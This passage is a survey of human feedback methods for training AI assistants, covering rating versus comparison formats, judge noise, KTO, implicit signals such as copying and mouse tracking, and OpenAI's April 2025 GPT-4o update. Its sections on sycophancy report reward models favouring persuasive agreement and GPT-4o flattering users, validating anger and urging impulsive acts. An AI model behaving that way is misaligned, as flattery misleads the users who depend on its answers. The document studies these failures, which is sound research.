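A judge's strictness or generosity shifts both scores by the same offset, so it cancels out when the judge compares two responses. If A's quality is 5 and B's is 4, a strict judge with an offset of −1 scores them 4 and 3, and a generous judge with an offset of +1 scores them 6 and 5. Both would choose A. Thumbs ratings still depend on the offset. If both judges give a thumbs up to anything they would score 5 or more, the strict one gives both responses a thumbs down and the generous one gives both a thumbs up, so their ratings don't show that A is better.

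Comparing two responses cancels out only the biases a judge applies equally to both, so it doesn't remove a habit of favouring whichever response comes second. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes an Nvidia dataset in which judges preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. The second responses also received higher helpfulness scores slightly more often, so they may simply have been better.

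The subtraction also removes whatever the two responses have in common, including whether either was acceptable. Nvidia therefore let its judges answer that neither response was valid. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, propose using thumbs first to sort a large pool quickly into good and bad candidates, then using comparisons to rank the good ones, which thumbs do poorly. Their method beat the existing ones in simulations. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, also found a realistic setting in which combining ratings and comparisons worked better than using either alone.

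When Meta's engineers trained their chat characters, they wanted to find the prompts their model handled worst. Nie and colleagues found that low average scores from the reward model were an unreliable guide, because the scores often reflected things like the length of the response or the conversation. Judges had only compared responses to the same prompt with each other, so the training data didn't establish how scores for different prompts should relate.

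### Whether scores and choices agree

If people scored responses perfectly, their scores would show which of two responses they prefer. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested this with responses from Alpaca-7B, an early open model. People scored single responses from 1 to 7 and, independently of the scores, chose between pairs of the same responses or called them equal. The table covers 500 pairs.

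| | Chose neither | Chose the first | Chose the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| First scored higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Second scored higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

Scores and choices agreed on only 40.6% of pairs, but they produced opposite winners in 14.2%. In another 45%, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, as one would expect if a seven-point scale is too coarse to separate similar responses. When both formats produced a winner, it was the same one about 66% of the time. The paper presents all the disagreement, 59% of pairs, as an inconsistency problem, which makes the conflict sound worse than it is.

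Even 66% is low, but people also disagree when they use the same format. In a related check, one person's choice matched the majority choice of three others 62.7% of the time, with a tie on only one side counted as half a match. Much of the conflict between scores and choices could therefore be ordinary disagreement between judges.

Whether people compared or scored responses also affected which system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on choices, both supplied by an AI judge, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people compared the results with those of an older OpenAI model, the choice-trained version won 45.1% of the time and the score-trained version 39.2%, against 33.9% with no selection. When people scored the responses instead, the choice-trained version gained 4.3 percentage points over no selection and the score-trained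 version gained 5.

Ratings and choices agree much more closely in Nvidia's data. Each judge scored both responses from 1 to 5 and then chose between them, and the strength of the choice correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores. Someone who has just given one response a 4 and the other a 2 is unlikely to choose the one they gave a 2. Nvidia also discarded outliers and averaged three judges per pair, which removes much of the noise that remained in the Alpaca study. But when two responses had equal helpfulness scores, the judges consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Choices can therefore reveal differences too small to change the score.

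In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of how to judge paintings, five experts judged the same pictures both by comparing them with each other and by scoring them from 1 to 5. The experts' rankings agreed more closely with comparisons (0.795, where 1 is perfect agreement) than with scores (0.697). Part of that advantage may come from combining many comparisons into each expert's ranking, which averages out slips. The scores were noisier, but only they could show how pictures from different categories ranked against each other.

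For training, the feedback format seems to matter less than the Alpaca study might suggest. Wang and colleagues tested reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of responses in which the better one is known. Training on helpfulness scores gave an overall accuracy of 93.0%, and training on plain choices gave 91.5%. Counting a strong preference up to three times as much as a slight one raised the accuracy for choices to 92.7%. Training first on scores and then on these weighted choices gave 93.7%.

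### How much better

When people only choose the better of two responses, a corrected typo counts as much as a corrected medical error. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no training method based on choices alone can always find the model a developer would most prefer, because two developers could make identical choices on every prompt and still disagree about which prompts matter. In one example, model A fixes a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, while model B makes small improvements to two other answers, worth 0.2 each. Model B wins two of the three prompts even though model A is far better overall.

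The Bradley–Terry formula is used to estimate how strongly people prefer one response over another from how often they choose each. This doesn't help here, because nearly everyone would choose the response without the mistake, whether it is a typo or a medical error. Most datasets also contain only one choice per pair, so there is no frequency to measure.

Whitfill and Slocum asked judges how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one, and collected over 25,000 answers. Judges said this took 6% to 10% longer than just choosing the better response. In a small test, two models differed on only three prompts, so a judge could say which model was better overall. Training on the amounts favoured the judge's preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on choices.

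The benefit was less clear in ordinary training. The two methods reproduced the judges' choices about equally often on new pairs (51.6% and 51.1%). Weighted by the amounts people had named, the figures were 56.7% for training on amounts and 52.8% for training on choices. When the responses differed mainly in style, training on choices did better, by 66.7% to 55.6%. The researchers wanted this trade-off. But nobody actually paid, and people may not have a very firm idea of what a better chatbot answer is worth to them.

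A scale with more options adds little if judges rarely use the middle ones. In a pilot for *IntelliAsk* (2026), which trains models to ask good research questions, over 85% of ratings on a five-point scale were ones or fives. YouTube users also rarely gave videos a middling number of stars.

Asking for more detail adds little time when judges spend most of their time reading. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) reports that judges took 419 seconds to choose between two long responses to a difficult question, and 455 seconds if they also marked the passages they liked and disliked. In Sparling and Sen's survey, people took about four seconds per film because they had already seen it. A simpler scale can therefore save a good share of the time spent rating a film, but very little of the time spent judging long responses.

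### Learning from thumbs without pairs

A thumbs up or down rates a single response without comparing it to another, so the usual training on comparisons can't use it directly. In *KTO* (2024), Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced a method that learns from such ratings, and noted that recommender systems have long learned from sparse binary feedback. KTO stands for Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, after two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses.

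The method measures how much more likely the model has become to write a response than the fixed model it started from:

r = log (probability under the current model / probability under the starting model)

It then compares r with a baseline z, which is the average of r over the model's own responses. With σ for the logistic function, the value of a response is

λ₁ × σ(β(r − z)) after a thumbs up

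λ₂ × σ(β(z − r)) after a thumbs down

The penalty is λ₁ or λ₂ minus this value. The constant β controls how quickly the curve flattens, and the weights λ₁ and λ₂ let engineers compensate when one kind of thumb is much rarer than the other.

The baseline, z, takes the place of the second response in a pair. Suppose z is 0.2, the constants are all 1, and the model has become twice as likely to write a certain response, so r is 0.69. If the response gets a thumbs up, the value is σ(0.69 − 0.2) = 0.62 and the penalty is 0.38, which training reduces by making the response even more likely. If it gets a thumbs down, the penalty is 0.62, which training reduces by making the response less likely.

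*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) extends the idea to models that refine a whole passage in steps instead of writing it word by word. But the baseline describes the model, not the judge, so it doesn't correct for a strict judge's lower ratings. If strict judges see mostly medical questions, the model will be trained as if its medical answers were bad.

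### Asking the same judge twice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studies how assistants should use what they remember about a user. Ten participants repeated their choices between stored responses after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They chose the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. They did so in 73.9% of cases where they had first called one response much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. You would expect a difference in this direction, but with so few comparisons it could be chance.

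If a judge has a stable preference and departs from it equally often on both occasions, 68% agreement implies a departure rate of 20%, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Even a reward model that predicted each judge's stable preferences perfectly would then match only 80% of single choices. Noise limits the prediction of film ratings in the same way, and that limit is called the magic barrier. The two levels of noise aren't comparable, though, because how often a judge repeats a choice depends on how closely matched the two responses are, while the film-rating studies measured correlations across films of very different appeal.

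Judgements that depend less on taste can be more consistent. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, and no repeated rating differed from the original by more than one point.

People score replies least consistently when they have little basis for a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, a public dataset of scored chatbot conversations, for cases where one person had given identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They found 44 and judged that 25 of them gave no plausible basis for a preference. One person had scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. These cases show how large the noise can get but not how common it is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent.

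Ghafouri and colleagues also studied ratings of how harmful prompts were. Removing the least consistent judges changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, mostly because the consistent judges saw more harm. They take this as evidence that inconsistent ratings are biased, not just noisy. But as with film ratings, someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 will look consistent whatever they think.

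### One judge or three

A company with a fixed budget can have three people judge each pair of responses, or have one person judge each pair and cover three times as many pairs. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge which of two chat responses was more engaging. They then trained reward models on three versions of the labels: only those from unanimous pairs, all labels including contradictory ones, and one random label per pair. The table shows how often each model picked the response that people preferred. One type of model scores each response separately, and the other compares the two directly.

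| Training labels | Separate scores, tested on random labels | Separate scores, tested on unanimous pairs | Reads both, tested on random labels | Reads both, tested on unanimous pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 59.0% | 66.8% | 59.1% | 67.1% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% | 60.6% | 72.9% |
| All labels | 58.9% | 70.6% | 61.5% | 72.1% |
| One random label | 60.2% | 71.0% | 60.7% | 72.5% |

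On pairs where the judges were unanimous, the three versions scored within a percentage point of one another. One label per pair was enough for training, probably because different judges' errors partly cancel across many pairs. Single labels worked less well for testing. Measured against one randomly chosen label per pair, training seemed to improve the models by at most 2.4 points, and by almost nothing in two cases. The unanimous pairs showed gains of about 4 to 6 points, so a company that tested only against single labels might have discarded a useful model.

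Unanimous pairs are also easier, so the two tests differ in difficulty as well as noise. Testing only on unanimous pairs leaves out the pairs on which people disagree, where a model that learns only the majority's taste does the most harm to people who don't share it. Nie and colleagues add that their result concerns engagement, and that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement.

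*ResponseRank* (2025) follows a similar division, training on one random label out of four per pair and testing on the majority verdict.

Published agreement figures should be read carefully, because researchers can raise them by discarding data. Nvidia's raw choices had an agreement of 0.489, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Keeping the three most similar judgements per pair and dropping pairs with a wide spread raised it to 0.843, and dropping near-ties raised it to 0.878. Much of that rise is an automatic result of the filtering. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators scored 300 responses, with an average correlation of 0.967 between pairs of annotators. The figure for repeated ratings on MovieLens is lower, at 0.86, but it measures how closely people's ratings match their own earlier ones rather than other people's.

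### Agreeable, persuasive and long responses

Adding more judges doesn't correct a bias they all share. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) looked for such biases in 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers for the AI company Anthropic chose the more helpful response. They used an AI model to label each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, and a statistical model to estimate how each feature affected the choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which response judges chose, and judges also favoured truthful responses. No single feature changed the probability that a response was chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

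The researchers then wrote prompts around 266 misconceptions and asked five crowdworkers to compare each pair of responses, one a helpful correction and the other a persuasive response that agreed with the mistake. The crowdworkers usually chose the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. They didn't hold the mistaken beliefs and couldn't look anything up, so those who chose the sycophantic response were failing to spot a false but convincing argument rather than responding to flattery. That is closer to a bias towards confident writing, although the experiment didn't vary confidence separately. The test was also severe because the researchers had picked each sycophantic response as the most persuasive of 4,096.

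The reward model used for Claude 2 had a similar weakness. It scored the sycophantic response above a bare correction 95% of the time. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the sycophantic response above a correction with an explanation 45% of the time.

The newest evidence separates sycophancy from agreeing with someone who is right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to label how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. They covered HH-RLHF, votes by users of the public website Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, whose annotators came from five countries. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which people preferred the response that agreed more with the user, minus the share in which they preferred the one that agreed less.

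| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred the more agreeable response | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred the less agreeable response | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

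When the responses differed in agreeableness, people chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this weakens the simple claim that human feedback teaches models to flatter, because much of the preference for agreeable responses appears where agreement is appropriate.

That conclusion fits Community Alignment well and Chatbot Arena less well. Arena's gap was far larger for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones, although the estimate may come from little more than a hundred pairs. Of the three groups, only Arena's voters judge as real users of the system. People may be more forgiving of flattery when they receive it themselves, but the comparison can't settle this because the datasets also differ in their questions and in the models that answered.

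The evidence on length is mixed. Bansal and colleagues found no noticeable difference in length between chosen and rejected responses, but responses were limited to 128 tokens (roughly 100 words), which left little room for padding. Whitfill and Slocum cite several later studies in which longer replies and polished style won without fixing factual errors. A longer answer may also deserve to win because it contains more of what the user needs. Without trying to separate the two cases, Meta's engineers filtered out pairs whose responses differed too much in length or number of emojis, to make the reward model less likely to learn either as a shortcut.

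## What chat logs reveal about rare thumbs and other reactions

Companies that run AI assistants also keep logs of how ordinary users react. Unlike many paid judges, these users asked the questions themselves and need the answers, but they rarely rate them.

Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench*, counted signs of dissatisfaction in 40,000 sampled conversations with a popular Chinese assistant.

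| Sign of dissatisfaction | Times found |
|---|---|
| Repeating the request | 10,337 |
| Rephrasing the request | 4,773 |
| Skimming the answer | 756 |
| Complaining | 199 |
| Dismissing the answer in words | 187 |
| Pressing "dislike" | 65 |

At most 0.16% of conversations had a dislike, since some may have had more than one. The users had volunteered to share their logs, so the general public may press the button even less. Thumbs were a little more common on Cider Chat, a coding assistant. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that over nine weeks, 372 users gave a thumbs up or down on about 200 of 36,000 turns (0.6%), in 2% of their conversations.

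A different button probably wouldn't bring in many more ratings. Netflix reported three times as many ratings when it replaced stars with thumbs, but assistants already have thumbs. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), people who tried several designs mostly preferred thumbs to five stars, a text link or a flag. But some didn't use the thumbs for problems that seemed serious, such as a potentially harmful answer, because they thought the thumbs were only for voting. Thumbs data may therefore leave out some of the worst failures.

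Hong and colleagues point out that pressing the feedback button does almost nothing for the user's task. If an assistant misreads a question, the user gets further by typing another message. Others give up: some participants interviewed for *Feedback by Design* (2026) stop giving feedback once an assistant has got basic things wrong more than twice, and some abandon a task within 15 to 20 minutes if it isn't working. A user who gave up silently can look the same in the log as one who got what they needed.

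### Repeated requests and skimmed answers

Hong and colleagues identified repeats and rephrasings by measuring how closely a message resembled the one before it, and complaints by matching messages against a list of typical phrases. A language model then checked the matches. Repeats are ambiguous, because someone who enjoyed a joke may ask for another in the same words. Even if only 1% of the repeats came from satisfied users, those repeats would still outnumber the dislikes.

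The rule for a skimmed answer has two conditions:

time until the next message ÷ characters in the answer < 0.15 seconds

time until the next message < 30 seconds

A user counts as skimming a 100-character answer if they reply within 15 seconds. The limit rises to 30 seconds at 200 characters and stays there for longer answers. Answers in the researchers' test set averaged about 750 to 840 characters, so for typical answers the rule identifies users who replied within 30 seconds.

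The researchers set these limits by studying skimmed answers that came just before a dislike. Those cases show that some dissatisfied users reply quickly, but not that most quick replies come from dissatisfied users. A user who finds the date they wanted in the first line can also ask another question ten seconds later.

*Learning through Discernment* (2026) describes a small model that learns from users' reactions, with more cautious labelling rules. The rules treat silence, sarcasm, moving on without comment and thanks for the effort as no clear verdict. This leaves fewer labels to learn from, but it avoids counting users as unhappy because they read quickly.

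### Predicting likes and dislikes

If a model could predict how users feel about an answer, a company could estimate the feedback that users don't give. Hong and colleagues tested 26 language models on 1,000 answers with positive feedback and 1,000 with negative feedback. The models received the conversation and the answer but not the user's reaction.

| Judge | Correct on liked answers | Correct on disliked answers | Overall |
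|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, the best untrained model | 89.1% | 61.5% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek V3, the worst | 99.7% | 11.6% | 55.6% |
| Model trained on users' feedback | 82.1% | 72.4% | 77.2% |

All 26 untrained models were biased towards "satisfied". Hong and colleagues suspect that models detect factual mistakes more easily than tiresome answers. Only 11% of the disliked answers failed mainly because of a factual error, while 34% were wordy or repetitive and 25% left the task incomplete. The bias may also be sensible in ordinary use, where far fewer than half of all answers get a dislike, even though it lowers scores on this test.

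The model trained on about 17,000 answers that users had liked or disliked beat the best untrained model by only 1.9 percentage points overall, but it was much better at recognising disliked answers. Three people with experience in customer-service call centres scored 66%, 68% and 74% on samples of 50 answers. The samples are too small to show that the models are better than people, but the scores suggest that an answer's text only partly determines how a user will react. Asking five models to infer what kind of person the user was before judging the answer raised their accuracy by an average of 4.5 points.

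Results on an evenly split test can also mislead about how useful a detector would be. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 answers dissatisfy the user. At the rates in the table, the trained model would flag 36 of those 50, along with 170 of the 950 good answers, so only about one flag in six would be right. Claude Opus 4.7 would flag 31 bad answers and 104 good ones, so it would find fewer bad answers but raise fewer false alarms for each one it found.

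Adding "neutral" as a third option lowered accuracy. Many models labelled difficult disliked answers neutral, which Hong and colleagues call "neutral escape", and Claude models did this with over a third of the disliked answers. Accuracy fell partly because every answer in the test was labelled positive or negative, so "neutral" was always wrong. In a real log, where most answers get no clear reaction, it might often be right. The experiment does show that the models' uncertainty is concentrated in bad answers, so a company that ignored neutral predictions would overestimate how satisfied its users were.

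### Feedback in users' replies

Users who don't press buttons often use their next message to explain what went wrong. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied such replies in two public collections. WildChat contains conversations with GPT models from people who got free access in exchange for sharing their logs. LMSYS comes from Chatbot Arena, where people go to test and compare models.

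The researchers labelled 108 conversations by hand. In LMSYS, 43 of 74 second messages contained feedback on the previous answer, and in WildChat 30 of 34 did. From the fifth message on, almost every message did (24 of 25 and 85 of 86). Praise was rare, and the overall shares are so high partly because the definition of feedback includes rephrasing a request and asking for missing information. For example, "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" counts as negative feedback.

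Praise was also a risky guide to what a model should do. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average in both collections. In LMSYS, many came from people who were trying to talk a model out of its safety rules and praised it to encourage it to go further. A system trained to repeat whatever earned praise would learn from those conversations too. In WildChat, praise tended to follow clear and demanding requests.

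Labelling by hand is slow, so Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to find feedback in the remaining conversations. On the fully labelled conversations, it detected whether a message contained feedback with only 41.6% accuracy. Feedback was so common there that labelling every message as feedback would have been more accurate. The training data described next depend on this detector, so they probably contain many errors.

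Liu and colleagues then tested whether the content of a complaint helps train a model. They took conversations with negative feedback and used GPT-4o-mini to write a better answer to the original question. In one version they gave it only the question, and in the other they also gave it the first answer and the user's complaint. They trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, on the new answers and tested them on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions, and WildBench, which contains longer and more complex requests from real users.

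| Model and source of conversations | MT-Bench, question only | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, question only | WildBench, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint raised scores on the short questions in three of four cases, but it lowered every score on the long ones. Vicuna's WildBench score fell below the 26.0 it had before any training.

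Liu and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Training on complaints may improve a model on easy tasks but not hard ones, or it may teach the model to guess at things the user didn't ask for. For example, someone might ask for a packing list for a weekend away, then complain that it has nothing for camping with a baby. The improved answer includes a tent and nappies, but training pairs it with the original question, which mentioned neither camping nor a baby. Guessing at unstated needs can help when a question is short and vague, but WildBench's requests state what the user wants in detail, so guesses are more likely to break the instructions.

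Another comparison on LMSYS fits the guessing explanation. Given only the original question, a reward model scored the answer written without the complaint higher 81% of the time. But even when the reward model was also given the complaint, the answer written to address it scored higher only 48% of the time. GPT-4o-mini may therefore have gained little from the complaint, perhaps because it was already much stronger than the models users had complained about.

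A later study of WildChat had more success using replies to score answers rather than to rewrite them. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) extracted 186,000 pieces of feedback that they considered reliable and trained a reward model on them without pairwise comparisons. The model performed as well as or better than conventional reward models, and it improved when the feedback came from more users. Scoring avoids the packing-list problem because nobody has to write a new answer that fits both the question and a later complaint.

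### Whether the complaint was fair

A user can also reject an answer that did exactly what they asked. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, describes a way to record the user's attitude separately from whether it was justified. The data come from senior software engineers at the company who used a coding assistant in their daily work. They cover 125,528 tasks and 535,737 rounds, each an engineer's message and the assistant's response.

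A Qwen model read every message after the first in each task and labelled how the engineer reacted to the previous response. It also had to quote the words that supported each label and judge whether the engineer's view was reasonable. If the assistant had followed its instructions correctly but the engineer rejected the work, the message would count as negative but unfair. The model labelled 76.6% of the messages neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive.

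The model labelled 98.9% of the engineers' evaluations reasonable, and only about 0.8% of the negative ones unfair. These figures probably overstate what anyone could establish from the log. The team had removed most of the output from the assistant's tools before labelling, so often the only evidence that the code didn't work was the engineer's statement. Senior engineers may also be unusually fair judges of code. Some Chatbot Arena visitors praised harmful answers, which suggests that feedback from the public would need more filtering.

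The team reports that 60.8% of rounds in failed tasks were labelled negative, compared with 7.6% in successful ones, and takes this as evidence that the labels are consistent. This is weak evidence, because the same model also classified the tasks as failed or successful and may have relied on the same complaints to do so.

Training on the labels is a more independent check. The Qwen team adapted KTO, the method that learns from unpaired thumbs, to make work that engineers rejected less likely and work they approved more likely. The trained model solved 59.8% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, compared with 54.2% for a model trained to imitate all the logged work equally. Even rejected responses contain a lot of competent code, and leaving them out of training lowered the average score on three programming tests from 41.8% to 37.2%.

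### Mouse and eye movements

Reading behaviour can be recorded even when the user never replies. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded it from 59 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. The workers asked questions about topics they had chosen, and in 695 tasks they compared two answers side by side. About ten times a second, the website logged the mouse's position and used a webcam to estimate where the worker was looking. The researchers then tried to predict from this data which answer each worker preferred.

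| Information used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Text of the question and answers | 55% |
| Text length and eye movements | 61% |
| Text length and mouse movements | 63% |
| Text length, eye and mouse movements | 64% |

Workers tended to spend longer on the answer they preferred and to read further into it. Mouse data was especially useful for long answers, because workers had to move the mouse over an answer to scroll. That part of the signal depends on the layout and would be missing on a phone.

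The 64% accuracy figure is probably too high, because Chang and colleagues picked the 50 most useful measurements using all the data, including the cases they later used for testing. With every measurement included, accuracy was 61%, which is still better than with text alone.

The researchers also used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models, and had GPT-4.1-mini score the results from 1 to 10. The most accurate predictions didn't produce the best models. Predictions from text raised the average score by 0.12, those from mouse data by 0.35, and those from mouse and eye data together by 0.19.

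In a small check with 30 questions and one of the models, people's scores fell by 0.41 after training on text-based predictions and rose by 0.38 after training on mouse and eye data. GPT-4.1-mini had scored both as equal improvements. The result supports using behavioural data, but the raters agreed only weakly with one another and didn't assess the mouse-only training, which had gained the most.

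This kind of reward model can't easily replace the ordinary kind. It requires data on how someone read an answer, but RLHF requires scores for many new answers that nobody has read. Each round of training would require people to read the latest answers and agree to be tracked.

### Inferring satisfaction from copying

Copying is another reaction that users give without pressing a feedback button. Inverse propensity weighting can't make up for the missing copies, because it needs ratings to weight and an uncopied answer doesn't come with one. ImplicitRM, the method that Wang and colleagues propose instead, adapts a formula that Lin and colleagues published in 2024 for recommender systems. It starts from their two-part model of copying:

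copied = liked × disposed to act

Each condition is 1 if it holds and 0 if not. Let p be the probability that the user liked the answer, and a the probability that they were disposed to copy an answer of that kind. The probability of a copy is then p × a. Every answer belongs to one of four hidden groups, and only one of them produces copies. For an uncopied answer, the probabilities of the other three are

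liked, not disposed to act: p(1 − a) / (1 − pa)

disliked, disposed to act: (1 − p)a / (1 − pa)

disliked, not disposed to act: (1 − p)(1 − a) / (1 − pa)

Suppose users like 70% of an assistant's answers to factual questions and 70% of its casual replies. They copy text from the factual answers 80% of the time, but from the casual replies only 5% of the time.

| | Factual question | Casual conversation |
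|---|---|---|
| Share of answers copied | 56% | 3.5% |
| Uncopied: liked, not disposed to act | 32% | 69% |
| Uncopied: disliked, disposed to act | 55% | 2% |
| Uncopied: disliked, not disposed to act | 14% | 30% |

With the formula, the missing copy is fairly strong evidence against the factual answer. It is almost no evidence against the conversation, since the chance that the user liked it falls only from 70% to 69%.

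In practice nobody knows p or a, so Wang and colleagues train one small network to estimate each, and repeat three steps:

1. The networks estimate p and a for each answer from its text and the prompt.
2. The formulas turn these estimates into probabilities for the four groups.
3. Training moves each network towards those probabilities. A copied answer counts as fully liked, while an uncopied conversation like the one in the table counts as 69% liked and 31% disliked.

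The network that estimates p then serves as the reward model. Wang and colleagues prove that its training is unbiased if the group probabilities are correct. That condition is hard to meet, because the log records only copies, which give an estimate of p × a but not of p or a separately. If people copy a conversation 3.5% of the time, p could be 0.7 and a 0.05, or p could be 0.05 and a 0.7.

The three steps don't resolve this by themselves. Starting from p = 0.7, the average label in the third step is 0.035 × 1 + 0.965 × 0.689 = 0.70, so the estimate doesn't change. Starting from p = 0.05, the same calculation gives 0.05, and the system continues to predict that users dislike the conversation. Something else has to separate the two cases, such as good starting values or different limits on what each network can learn. Researchers who corrected the LaunchCast ratings lacked similar information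 and got it from a small sample of ratings for randomly chosen songs.

### Testing the assumptions about copying

The formula also assumes that nobody copies an answer they dislike, but people may copy a ridiculous answer to show a friend or broken code to find the fault. Hong and colleagues similarly warn that sharing can express satisfaction or a wish to complain. The error matters most where copying is rare. In 1,000 of the casual conversations above, users copy 35 answers they liked. If they also copied 3% of the 300 they disliked, those nine misleading copies would make up a fifth of the total. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that later methods allow for noisy copies.

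The ImplicitRM paper tests its method on three public datasets in which people or AI models had already scored the answers. It converts each score to liked or disliked, then simulates which answers users would copy. The table shows how much of the variation in the true labels each method explained on new answers.

| Dataset | Uncopied treated as disliked | Best other method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
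| HelpSteer | 12% | 28% | 31% |
| UltraFeedback | 15% | 48% | 52% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 55% | 75% | 79% |

ImplicitRM did best on all three, although existing methods achieved most of the same improvement over the naive approach. ImplicitRM's advantage over the naive approach was largest when only 10% of liked answers led to a copy, which is encouraging because real feedback is rare.

The simulated users never copied an answer they disliked, so the tests couldn't show what happens when real users do. They were also always disposed to act on an answer they liked, and had a 50% chance of being disposed to act on one they disliked. This seems to conflict with the theory's assumption that, for a given answer, this disposition doesn't depend on liking. Wang and colleagues then set how common copying was by hiding or restoring copies of liked answers at random. Every liked answer therefore had the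 same chance of a copy, whatever its topic, so the simulation lacked the difference between factual questions and casual conversation that motivated the method.

A stronger test would use a real log and ask a random sample of users whether they liked an answer, including answers they hadn't copied. Their replies would show whether uncopied conversation pleases people as often as the method estimates, and could also provide the information needed to separate p from a.

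## What happened when assistants were trained on users' reactions

OpenAI and Meta have both trained assistants to give the kinds of answers users react well to. The evidence on how this worked comes from OpenAI's accounts of an update that went wrong, Meta's randomised tests on live products, and experiments with simulated users.

### OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and it flattered people. One user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

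OpenAI trains ChatGPT with a combination of rewards for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. For this update it added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, and made other changes involving the assistant's memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

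A modest change in the weight given to thumbs can change which answer training favours. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.2 lower than a frank one on the main reward and 0.5 higher on predicted thumbs. If thumbs have a weight of 0.3, the flattering answer's total is 0.05 lower than the frank one's, but at a weight of 0.5 it is 0.05 higher, and training pushes the assistant towards flattery. These numbers are invented, because OpenAI has not published its weights.

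Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of OpenAI's required pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the users' positive response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because its measures included thumbs, choices between two answers and how much people used ChatGPT. A model trained to earn thumbs up should earn more of them even if its answers are no better. Recommender systems have a similar problem when developers check predictions against ratings that those predictions have influenced.

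In *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report employees' accounts of the decision. Four employees said that users in the A/B test preferred answers from the version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language.

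OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday 25 April, and users complained right away. Late on Sunday the company changed the standing instructions ChatGPT receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began returning everyone to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

It then promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would test for sycophancy before each release, give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some versions early and announce even small updates.

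### Return visits as a measure of success

OpenAI's first response to the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, included a plan to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) says OpenAI cares less about clicks and time spent than about whether people leave having done what they came for. The company also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. The post says OpenAI has "changed how we use feedback" but doesn't explain how.

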